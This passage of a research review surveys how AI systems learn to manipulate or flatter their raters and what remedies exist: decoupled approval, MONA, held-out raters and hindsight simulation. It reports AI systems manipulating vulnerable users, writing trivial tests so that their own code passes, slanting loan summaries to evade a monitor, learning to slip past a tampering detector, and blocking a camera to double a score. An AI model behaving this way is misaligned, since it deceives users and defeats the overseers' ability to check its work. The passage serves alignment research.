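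The researchers also tried adding other people's judgments to those of the users. They mixed in public safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data and included comparisons that paid workers had made for Anthropic. Harmful behaviour in therapy conversations barely fell, because the paid workers had judged different conversations and their choices did little to correct what users were rewarding in these. The test scores still improved, with the shift in quiz accuracy falling from 14 points to 6 and the toxicity figure from 12% to 4%, so a developer relying on the tests would have concluded that the added data had worked.

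Separate raters should also be harder to exploit because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can use only tactics that work on raters in general. The 55% calculation shows why this matters. If one paid rater in fifty rewarded harmful encouragement and the model couldn't identify that rater, the other 49 would outvote them. This protection weakens when raters chat with the model themselves, because their messages can reveal what they like.

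Anonymity doesn't help with weaknesses that everyone shares. A paid rater who can't see the booking tool's error is as easy to fool as a customer, and the answer can also mislead raters in other ways. Separate raters for booking help would therefore also need to see the tool's output.

An audience member at Carroll's talk suggested another kind of separation, in which developers identify susceptible users and leave their ratings out of training. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, since the traits that made users susceptible sometimes appeared in the chatbot's written reasoning. But developers would have to know which traits to look for, and the colour experiment shows that the relevant cue can be arbitrary. Excluding susceptible users also wouldn't work for false booking confirmations, because all users are susceptible to them.

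Reading the chatbot's reasoning is an unreliable way to detect the problem. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason in a private scratchpad before answering, the text almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. The text sometimes included explicit plans to manipulate the user, but a monitor looking only for stated bad intentions would miss most cases.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

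Language models simulated the users in these experiments, and in three of the four settings the same small model played both the chatbot and the user. The simulated approval of a troubled person may be a caricature. A model also scored every answer, whereas real users react to very few. Real ratings would give a chatbot far less information about each type of user, and the people who choose to rate might not be the susceptible ones.

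Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are artificial. The simulated booking tool fails every time, unlike real ones. In action advice, simulated users who took the risk enjoyed it and rated later answers more highly, whereas real people often regret such choices. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how often it does. They also argue that, because the chatbot learned to target a 2% minority, the danger requires only that a few real users give this kind of feedback.

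This reply works best for therapy talk, the only setting in which the researchers tested a small minority. They suggest that a chatbot could also single out people who would enjoy a risky choice, but they did not test this, and it would depend on how predictable those people were. Even in therapy talk, the 2% is a share of users who were already describing a destructive habit, so it is a much smaller group than 2% of everyone using a general assistant. The simulated minority may also have approved of harmful encouragement more consistently than real people would. The result is therefore good evidence that a minority's small share alone offers no protection, but it doesn't show how large a real minority would have to be for the chatbot to learn to target it.

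Another limitation is that the models are all small by the standards of 2026. The researchers found the same rise in harmful behaviour in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so it was not peculiar to Llama. Newer models could still differ in either direction. The training method can only reinforce answers that the chatbot already produces by chance, so stronger safety training might leave fewer harmful answers to reinforce. But Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to find manipulative strategies more easily. When they trained on conversations of up to ten turns, training was unstable and did not produce much more harm than training on short conversations, which they attribute to the weakness of their method.

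Nobody appears to have published a replication of the whole cycle with real people, in which users rate a chatbot, the chatbot is trained on their ratings, and researchers check how it treats the most susceptible users. Williams and colleagues say such a replication would be very costly and could be unethical in the settings they studied. They instead cite a user study in which Wen and colleagues found a similar effect with human evaluators in lower-stakes tasks.

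They also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This suggests a link, but companion apps may attract more vulnerable people to begin with, and the cases came to light through news reports rather than a comparison of platforms.

Other real-world evidence supports parts of the simulation. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations supports the therapy setting's premise that real users sometimes approve of answers that could mislead them. Han and colleagues' chatbot also learned to exploit real users' reactions, though in a far milder way, perhaps because its other rewards prevented worse behaviour. But the team reported averages, which can hide harm to a small share of users. In the simulation, a chatbot that was harming one user in fifty still had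 good averages.

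## Decoupled approval: rating an action the system did not take

In Williams and colleagues' simulation, an outside judge could delete harmful conversations, but the users' ratings still determined what the chatbot learned from the rest. Four years earlier, Uesato and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, decoupled approval. It changes what the rater rates, so it can keep the same rater even if the system has influenced her. The system takes one action, the rater rates another action it might have taken, and the system learns only from that rating.

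Uesato and colleagues are motivated by the case of a personal assistant that learns to make its user easier to satisfy, for example by encouraging a habit of giving high ratings. They call this tampering. The term covers any interference with the process that produces the feedback, whether the feedback comes from a person or a machine.

### One action to take, another to rate

In a simple version of the method, the assistant describes each proposed action to a supervisor, who scores it before the assistant acts. Even if the action then changes the supervisor, the change comes too late to affect that action's score. This version is impractical because someone has to be available to score every step in advance.

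Decoupled approval gets similar protection from randomness, and the rater can work in her own time. In a situation x, the system has a probability π of choosing each possible action. It makes two independent draws from these probabilities, an action a to take and an action q to ask about. It takes a, which may change the rater. The rater then gives q a score d, and training adjusts the system's parameters θ, the numbers that determine its behaviour:

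θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(q | x).

Moving θ in the direction ∇ log π(q | x) makes q more likely, and α sets the size of the step. The higher the score, the more the update raises the probability of q. Ordinary training uses the same rule with q equal to a, so the rater judges the action the system has just taken.

The score also has to measure approval, meaning the rater's view of the action as a whole, including its later consequences. Training can then be myopic, which means it credits each action only with its own approval score.

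### Why a uniform shift cancels

Suppose that action a changes the rater so that she adds an amount c to whatever she scores next. This is a uniform shift, because c depends on what the system did to her and not on the action she is judging. If r(q) is the score she would have given without the influence, the system receives r(q) + c. Leaving out x for brevity, and writing E for an average over the random draws, the average update is proportional to

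E[(r(q) + c) ∇ log π(q)] = E[r(q) ∇ log π(q)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(q)].

The system drew q independently of a, so q is independent of c, and the last term splits into a product of two averages. One of these, the average of ∇ log π(q), is zero. The gradient ∇ log π(q) equals ∇π(q) divided by π(q), and averaging over q multiplies each term by π(q), which leaves the sum of ∇π(q) over all possible actions. That sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. The influence therefore drops out, leaving the average update that an uninfluenced rater would have produced.

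In ordinary training, c and the gradient both depend on the same sampled action. The average of their product therefore doesn't factor into the product of their averages, and it pushes the system towards actions that raise c.

In an invented example, uninfluenced raters score candour 0.7 and flattery 0.5, and flattering someone adds 0.4 to all of that person's scores. If the user rates the answer she received, flattery scores 0.9 and candour 0.7. If the rating is decoupled and the system currently flatters half the time, the four combinations of received and rated answers are equally likely. The last column gives the score multiplied by the gradient. The gradient is +0.5 when the rated answer flatters and −0.5 when it is candid.

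| Answer given | Answer rated | Score | Push towards flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | Candid | 0.7 | −0.35 |
| Candid | Flattering | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Flattering | Candid | 1.1 | −0.55 |
| Flattering | Flattering | 0.9 | +0.45 |

The pushes average −0.05, so training reduces flattery at the same rate as it would with uninfluenced raters. Without decoupling, only the top and bottom rows can occur, and their pushes average +0.05, so training increases flattery. Decoupling works here because a flattered rater still scores candour 0.2 higher than flattery.

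Real rating scales have a maximum, so a score of 1.1 may not be possible in practice. If the maximum is 1, a flattered rater gives candour 1.0 and flattery 0.9, which halves candour's lead. With a larger shift, she would give both answers the maximum. A maximum can therefore erase candour's lead among flattered raters, though it cannot reverse it.

Independent draws are also not always enough. Uesato and colleagues built a second version of their method on Q-learning, in which the system keeps a running estimate of each action's value. In a simple test with one good action and one tampering action, the estimates favoured tampering on almost every step because the system's tendencies changed during training. When it tampered often, it also asked about tampering often, so most ratings of the tampering action came from periods when scores were inflated. The researchers corrected this by giving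 more weight to ratings of actions that the system seldom asked about. Across 100 runs from random starting points, the corrected version consistently favoured the good action in 98%, the uncorrected version in 15%, and a version without decoupling in none.

A developer who pools ratings from successive versions of an assistant could make the same mistake. Using the numbers above, suppose the developer collects equally many decoupled ratings in two periods, and the assistant flatters in 10% of its answers in the first period and 90% in the second. The rated answers have the same mix. Candour leads by 0.2 within each period, but when the periods are pooled, flattery averages 0.83 and candour 0.77, because most of the ratings of flattery come from the second period, when users were generous. Comparing answers only within a period, or side by side, avoids the error.

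### Agents that can move their own scores

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab, a simulated 3D world. In most simulations, feedback reaches the learning agent through a channel that it cannot tamper with. *REALab* (2020), which introduces the platform, argues that this setup may be unrealistic when an agent can corrupt the source of its feedback, such as a human supervisor. REALab therefore stores the feedback inside the world as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw.

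In the main task, an agent gathers small apples worth 1 point each, then stands on a sensor to unlock a door to a large apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent read from the blocks ever differed from the true score by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
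| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward, for reference | 6% | 14.8 |

"Policy gradient" is the update rule given earlier. The agent with a secure reward had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% was probably accidental. The best decoupled agent did no worse than that.

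Much of the improvement came from myopic approval, before decoupling was added. Agents that learned from myopic approval of their own actions tampered far less than the standard agent. They threw a block if they came across one on the way to an apple, but did not seek one out. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half. In another task, an approver that had learned to mark down tampering kept it at 3% or below in every approval-trained agent, with or without decoupling, compared with 68% in the standard agent. Decoupling seems to matter most when the approver cannot recognise tampering and the system comes across chances to tamper in its normal work, as an assistant always does when it talks to its raters.

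The detector failed in a similar way to Williams and colleagues' filter. When Uesato and colleagues tried the detector on an agent that had not trained against it, it fired in 98% of episodes. An agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. They suggest that, instead of training a system against a detector, developers could use the detector to decide whether to release the system, much as they might use held-out raters.

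The researchers also generated 1,000 small random environments in which tampering could outweigh the true scores. The decoupled agent reached at least 80% of the approver's own return in all of them, while the agent without decoupling did so in 35%. A neural network trained on the true rewards, rather than a person, supplied the approval, and its standards could not change. The experiments therefore show that decoupling protects against interference with how a score is recorded, but they are only indirect evidence about influence on a human rater.

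### When enough raters favour flattery

Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption of a uniform shift too strong for many real settings. It fails when an action specifically raises its own ratings, and they call such an action self-aggrandizing. Flattery is self-aggrandizing if it specifically raises the ratings of flattery.

Suppose, then, that the extra 0.4 goes only to flattering answers, and that a share s of the raters have shifted in this way. Candour still scores 0.7, while flattery averages

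0.5 + 0.4s,

which is higher once s exceeds 0.5. The threshold is candour's original lead divided by the size of the shift. If the shift were 0.8, a quarter of the raters would be enough, whereas a shift of less than 0.2 would never make flattery win. Side-by-side comparisons are less sensitive to extreme raters. If each rater simply picks the answer they like better, a strongly influenced rater still has only one vote, and the threshold stays at one half for any shift above 0.2.

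With decoupled approval, the rater may be someone the system has just flattered, so s depends on how often the system flatters. In this example, a system that flatters less than half the time learns to flatter less, which lowers s further until the flattery disappears. A system that starts above one half learns to flatter more. This fits with what Uesato and colleagues suspect, which is that their method can still work with selective shifts if the system rarely takes self-aggrandizing actions to begin with. An assistant that already flatters most people would not meet that condition.

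A separate pool of raters breaks the link between the system's flattery and s, which removes the incentive to influence. Fresh raters do the same if the system cannot influence them within the episode. But if more than half of the raters have acquired a taste for flattery elsewhere, their ratings will be biased and training will still teach the system to flatter, even though it has no incentive to influence them. PRISM-X, which returned to the same raters after two years, gives some evidence on how far real raters have shifted.

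A further difficulty is that an assistant can hardly ask about a flattering answer without showing it to the rater, whereas a robot can ask about throwing a block without throwing it. If the praise sways her as she reads, the shift in her rating depends on the answer she is rating, and the proof no longer applies. Praise for a café plan probably affects a stranger less than it affects the plan's owner, which is a reason to use separate raters rather than have the owner rate an alternative answer.

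### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee also requires raters who judge long-term effects well. Because training ignores later scores, each approval score has to account for all of an action's consequences. A rater comparing advice about the café would need to predict which answer is more likely to end in an unpaid lease. Uesato and colleagues note that decoupling can make this harder, since nobody sees what the untaken action would have led to.

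Learning from ratings requires some assumption about how they go wrong. If influence replaced every score with the same number, the ratings would contain no information. More generally, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that no learning method can be relied on to do well if any pattern of true scores is possible and so is any corruption of them.

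The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image in which every true score r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes to match, so that the observed scores stay the same. In the café example, a system that sees 0.7 for candour and 0.9 for flattery could be in either of these worlds:

| | True score, candour | True score, flattery | Effect of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original world | 0.7 | 0.5 | Adds 0.4 to flattery |
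| Mirror world | 0.3 | 0.5 | Adds 0.4 to both |

Candour is better than flattery by 0.2 in the original world and worse by 0.2 in the mirror world. A system that flatters with probability p loses 0.2p on average in the original world and 0.2(1 − p) in the mirror world. Whatever p is, one of these losses is at least 0.1, half the loss from the worst possible choice. Everitt and colleagues prove the same bound of one half for every learning method, and more data of the same kind does not improve it.

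A developer therefore needs knowledge about the ratings that can't be learned from the ratings themselves. Everitt and colleagues suggest that designers might ensure feedback is sound in certain situations, such as when a robot is back in the laboratory. Raters known to be free of the system's influence could serve a similar purpose. Decoupled approval instead relies on knowing that influence moves all of a rater's scores together.

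### Path-specific objectives

In their work on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues treat decoupled approval as one case of a broader method. They call a part of the world delicate if designers cannot easily specify what it should be like and a system could do harm by deliberately steering it. A user's preferences are delicate, since few designers would want to write down which preferences she should have.

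A path-specific objective credits an action only with the reward that does not come from changing the delicate part. Training scores the action as if that part had developed the way it would have under some default action. In the café owner's case, flattery would score 0.5, the rating she would have given it if the assistant had never flattered her, and candour would score higher, at 0.7. Decoupled approval uses another random draw from the system's own behaviour as the default.

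Once the assistant has flattered a user, nobody can observe how she would have rated its actions without the flattery. When effects build up over several steps, experiments alone generally cannot recover those ratings. Farquhar and colleagues offer three approximations. Developers can simulate how her preferences would have changed under a trusted system, extrapolate from how preferences usually change, or hold her preferences at their starting values. Ratings from a separate pool of people who have not used the system are another rough approximation, although these people also differ from her in other ways.

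Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the resulting behaviour with a toy problem. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and gets a reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round for a reward of 1, but if the person has already fallen in, it takes the short path. By the same logic, an assistant with no incentive to make users want praise would still exploit a desire for praise they already had.

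A second experiment used the recommender simulation built by Krueger and colleagues, in which users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, and the recommendations lost little accuracy. Some drift occurred even when the recommendations were random. Accurate recommendations caused more drift because they showed users the same favourite topics repeatedly.

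### MONA

Farquhar later led a team at Google DeepMind that developed the other part of Uesato and colleagues' method, myopic training on far-sighted approval. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) named their version Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest sum of immediate and expected later rewards. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be. The overseer makes this judgment without seeing what the action leads to.

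MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. Reward hacking means earning high reward by doing something the system's designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues use the diagram test from *Agent Incentives* to prove that a MONA system has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. In a long conversation, if an early compliment led to higher ratings later, those ratings would not add to the compliment's reward. The system still has an incentive to sway the approver's opinion of the current action, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve sycophancy within a single answer.

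They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

In the first, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A separate model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. The system therefore helped set the standard for judging its own work, much as an assistant does when it changes its user's taste. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, it was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked for code to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA system earned less training reward, but its code did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had kept out of training.

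The second setting was a loan decision. The model summarised an application, with a monitor penalising any mention of nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while income minus expenses did so only 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one −1, so a system that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4, and MONA scored about that. Ordinary training scored higher without triggering the monitor, because the model learned to describe English applicants' finances more negatively than those of otherwise identical Welsh applicants.

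Farquhar and colleagues then tried a variant that they relate to decoupled approval. A frozen model, which training never changed, made the loan decision from the summary, and the result of that decision served as approval for the summary. This stopped the system from coordinating with its own later decisions, but the hacking returned. The system learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model's decisions followed nationality. Like a fresh rater, the frozen model had not adapted to the system over time, but the summary alone was enough to steer it. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its actual results.

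The third setting was a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects the first box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the team's published data that ordinary training led to this hack in 91.5% of cases and to the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

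MONA's drawback is that a system can learn only plans whose value the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues judged that systems of the time did not need MONA, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

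The grid results also relied on ideal approval, which the researchers computed from a policy that already played as intended. Heath replaced it with a learned approver that estimated how likely each move was to be part of intended play and how likely it was to be part of a hack. His best run showed no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. He attributes this to too little training, since his longest runs lasted about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original. Because the agent rarely completed the task, the run is weak evidence that the approver prevents cheating. His approver also learned from examples of the hack, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer cannot recognise one.

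## InstructGPT: paid raters, held-out raters and shared instructions

Decoupled approval keeps the same rater and changes which action she rates, whereas a separate pool gives the rating to someone else. A well-documented early example of this is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made in 2022 by training GPT-3 to follow instructions. OpenAI hired raters because it needed people to judge answers, not because it was trying to prevent influence. But it also tested whether people outside the training pool liked the models' answers, which is the obvious way to check such a pool.

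### Forty contractors and other people's prompts

Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. They wrote about a fifth of the prompts used to train the reward model, but mostly they judged answers to other people's requests.

The contractors didn't know the customers, so they had to infer what each one wanted, and they skipped prompts whose purpose was very unclear. At first they also marked whether an answer was potentially harmful. Ouyang and colleagues dropped that question because it required too much speculation about what the customer would do with the answer.

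To choose the contractors, the researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with them when labelling texts for sensitive content and ranking several answers to customers' prompts. They aimed for at least 75% agreement on both tasks. They also graded candidates' own answers to delicate prompts and asked them for which topics and cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech. Those who passed received training and detailed written instructions, and the researchers answered their questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room.

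Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this aligned the model to their own preferences as well as the contractors'. The raters were separate from the users, but the researchers deliberately kept them close to the developers.

### Two tests with held-out raters

For the first test, OpenAI hired more people from the same vendors, skipped the screening and used none of their judgments in training. These held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did. In a direct comparison of the largest models, labellers had chosen InstructGPT 85% of the time.

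This result is more informative because the researchers hadn't screened the held-out raters for agreement with them. But GPT-3 was a weak baseline, since it had never been trained to follow instructions and more often failed to attempt the right task. The held-out raters could have preferred InstructGPT even if it had learned several undesirable behaviors from the raters who trained it.

In the second test, the researchers divided the training raters into five groups, trained a reward model on the judgments of four and used it to predict the choices of the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time for the left-out raters and 72.4% for raters whose judgments were used in training. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the reward model's advantage over guessing was seven-eighths as large for the left-out raters.

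Neither figure could have come near 100%, because any two training raters made the same choice only 72.6% of the time. Even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match an individual rater only 73% to 84% of the time. The match would be 73% if the raters split evenly on some comparisons and agreed completely on the rest, and 84% if they disagreed equally often on all of them.

A simple formula shows what such tests can detect. Suppose rater i gives answer a the score

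r_i(a) = q(a) + c(a) + e_i(a),

where q is the score the answer deserves, c is an error that all the raters share and e_i is a quirk of that rater. A reward model fitted to a few people learns their quirks, and its predictions get worse when it meets someone new. This is overfitting, and the drop of 2.8 percentage points is a measure of it. Fitting the model to many people averages the quirks away and leaves q + c. A held-out rater's scores contain c too, so a reward model that has learned the shared error predicts her choices better than one that hasn't.

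How much of c a test can expose depends on how the held-out raters differ from the others. In the five-group test, all the raters had passed the same screening and had access to the same researchers. The held-out raters in the first test had not been screened, but they came from the same vendors and presumably worked from the same written instructions.

Anthropic ran a weaker check on an early assistant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their comparisons into two halves and fitted a reward model to each. They trained the assistant on one model's scores and tracked the other's. After about 150,000 training samples, the first model scored the assistant higher than the second did, a sign that the assistant had begun to exploit flaws peculiar to the first. However, they split the comparisons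 rather than the raters, so one rater's quirks could appear in both halves.

### How an instruction becomes a habit

When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed many factors involved. In fact, the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility (admitting what one doesn't know). Raters may have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model would then have learned to favour them too. The researchers did not test this explanation by changing the instruction.

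Held-out raters might miss the problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose raters without the instruction would score a candid answer about the café 1 and a heavily hedged one 0.5, and that the instruction adds 1 to the hedged answer's score. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, both the original raters and new raters given the same instruction prefer the hedged answer 62% of the time, so the model passes the test. Raters without the instruction would prefer it only 38% of the time, so a small group of them would be enough to reveal the error.

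This is a selective shift, but the researchers caused it, not the AI system. Instructions can still carry the system's influence if it has changed the people who write them. Developers often use their own assistant heavily, and they revise instructions during a project, as OpenAI's team did. A developer who has grown fond of the assistant's reassuring manner might tell raters to reward supportive answers. Every rater who followed that instruction, including those who had never used the assistant, would then help train it to be more reassuring.

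Ouyang and colleagues give no evidence that this happened with InstructGPT, but their project does suggest a safeguard. Raters put helpfulness to the user first during training, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Testing a model against a different standard from the one used in training can expose a fault in the original standard that new raters would probably repeat if they followed the old instructions.

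### Three jobs a rater might be doing

Whether it was a mistake to keep InstructGPT's raters so close to the researchers depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, in which case their decision counts because of whom they represent, whether or not it is correct.

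| Role | Who should rate | Is agreement a good check? | Independence from the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | Yes, especially with the designers' own labels | None needed |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Yes, among the raters | Raters must reach their own conclusions |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | No, because the community may be divided | Designers must not remove raters for dissenting |
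| Authority | A random, representative group | No, for the same reason | Designers must stay at arm's length and treat the result as more than advice |

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, which makes the screening and the chat room appropriate. He classes the Anthropic project as evidence. Bai and colleagues let their workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and chose those workers mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. The workers and the researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.

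Coyne objects that Anthropic also discussed hard cases with its workers on Slack, which reduced their independence. Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to keep pay fair and hear about problems, so the objection may be misplaced. His criticism of OpenAI's wording is stronger. OpenAI instructed raters to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the public's. Raters will differ in which they apply, and the reward model learns from the mixture.

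His framework concerns independence from designers, but it also helps with independence from the AI system. If raters extend the designers' judgment, separating them from the system achieves little unless the designers are also free of its influence. If raters supply evidence about facts, it matters most that they don't all make the same mistake. Coyne cites Condorcet's jury theorem, which formalizes this. If each rater is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 25 raters is right about 85% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If the same persuasive answers mislead all of them, the majority is right only 60% of the time, however many raters there are.

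Separation is harder to justify when raters represent a community. If most of its members use AI assistants, a pool of people who don't will misrepresent it. Under the authority model, excluding people because an assistant has changed their views would also deny them a say in how that assistant behaves. A developer may therefore have to choose between a representative pool and an uninfluenced one.

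Coyne recommends dividing the task so that different raters judge different qualities. Someone who can read the accounts would judge whether the café's rent exceeds its likely takings, since that is a question of fact. He would largely let the company decide how warmly the assistant should break the news, which is a matter of style. Asking raters only which answer is better combines the two judgments, so they can end up choosing bad advice because of its warm tone. Someone would still have to decide how much weight each judgment gets, and Coyne leaves open who that should be.

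### Raters told to trust themselves

Meta's Community Alignment dataset takes the opposite approach to InstructGPT's. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) report that 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons in 2025. Their instructions were to rely solely on their own opinion, ignore what the company or anyone else might value, and not be swayed by news or social media.

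Meta checked raters' work without requiring them to agree with the researchers. Each rater first completed ten practice tasks, including attention tests in which only one of four answers was relevant to the prompt. Auditors also read raters' written reasons for their choices. Meta removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed its checks, including some it suspected of using AI to write their reasons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers see where they disagree. For InstructGPT, usually only one contractor judged each comparison.

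In Coyne's terms, this is a good design for gathering evidence about people's preferences. It frees raters from the developers' opinions but not from influence they have already absorbed. The raters were also less separate from the system than InstructGPT's, because they wrote some of the opening prompts and every later message, and so were judging replies to their own messages.

Raters can also choose only among the answers they see. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues examined sets of four answers to everyday questions, all written by the same model. Averaged over 21 models, only 15% of the sets included an answer reflecting traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority. Yet many of the 15,000 people surveyed in the same five countries preferred such answers.

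To see how this affects training, the team used an AI judge as a rater that always picked the more traditional answer. They trained a small Llama model on its choices, then had the same judge compare the trained model with the original. They did this twice, changing only the answers the judge had to choose from. When those answers came from ordinary sampling, the trained model won 49% of the time, so it had learned nothing. When the researchers asked the model that wrote the answers for four that represented diverse values, the trained model won 81% of the time.

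The same could happen with flattery. If every answer an assistant gives praises the café plan, even raters who don't prefer praise can't teach it to be candid. Community Alignment reduces this risk by asking for diverse answers, but a single Llama model wrote them all, so raters can't choose a kind of answer that the model never produces.

### Who had held the conversations?

In 2023, a team at Anthropic looked for sycophancy in the preference data itself. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness data that Bai's team had collected. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature contributed to the raters' choices:

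P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Here φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does, and α is the weight of that feature. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors that raters would choose an answer, though raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

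The raters here were themselves the users. Bai and colleagues had their workers chat with the assistant about anything they liked and choose between two replies at every turn. An answer that matched the user's views therefore matched the rater's, or at least those she had expressed in the conversation. The finding shows what people reward when an assistant is talking to them, but leaves open whether separate paid raters would reward sycophancy towards strangers. Some of the effect may also be harmless, since an answer that respects a user's stated preference is often better.

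These workers were close to the position that separation is meant to avoid. About 20 of them supplied roughly 80% of the data. For about the last five weeks, Anthropic retrained the assistant roughly weekly on the growing data and gave the new versions to the workers. Bai and colleagues considered whether this had changed their raters. In one comparison, scores for some early models were closer together than in a previous experiment. The researchers attributed this mainly to a change in how they generated the answers, but suggested that workers' expectations might also have shifted after they had used better models.

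A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues did use raters other than the user. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. Five crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, then compared an answer that corrected the user with one that convincingly agreed. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

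Personal flattery can't explain those mistakes, because the agreeable answer agreed with somebody else. Some raters may have held the misconception themselves, and others may have found the false argument persuasive. The test was severe, since the researchers used a reward model to pick the most convincing of 4,096 attempts at each agreeable answer. Even so, it shows that separate raters need some way to check the facts, as they would with the false booking confirmations.

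## Hindsight simulation: raters who see the outcome before they judge

Even a fresh rater has to read the answer she is judging, and it can mislead her, as the well-argued misconceptions misled some crowdworkers.

An answer's tone can mislead raters about its accuracy. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told several models of the time to answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers who couldn't see these instructions marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers found too few errors overall, and the shortfall was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Wen and colleagues later found that RLHF can make a model's wrong answers more convincing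 to paid evaluators.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trace part of the problem to when people rate advice. Someone who rates it right after reading it has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that guess. They note that this applies to a separate evaluator as well as to the user. Their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the rater a simulated outcome before she judges.

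### Foresight and hindsight value

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot for advice. Let s be the state of the world, including whether a given television really has 8K. Let z be her state of mind after the conversation, and θ her tastes. EU(s, z; θ) is the utility she can expect if the world is in state s and she acts on z. Liang and colleagues define two ways of valuing the advice:

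foresight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from P(s | w).

Here b is what she believes about the world after hearing the advice. P is the belief of a world model, which predicts what happens next from the information w. The utility in both formulas depends on z, because the advice still determines what she buys. The formulas differ only in whose beliefs supply the prediction. An immediate rating approximates the foresight value, so a chatbot can raise the rating by making her more optimistic.

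During training, a user talks to the assistant and decides what to do. A world model, which can be an ordinary language model, then simulates the consequences of that decision. Its prompt leaves out the conversation, so nothing the assistant said can bias the prediction. The rater sees both the conversation and the simulated outcome before giving a rating.

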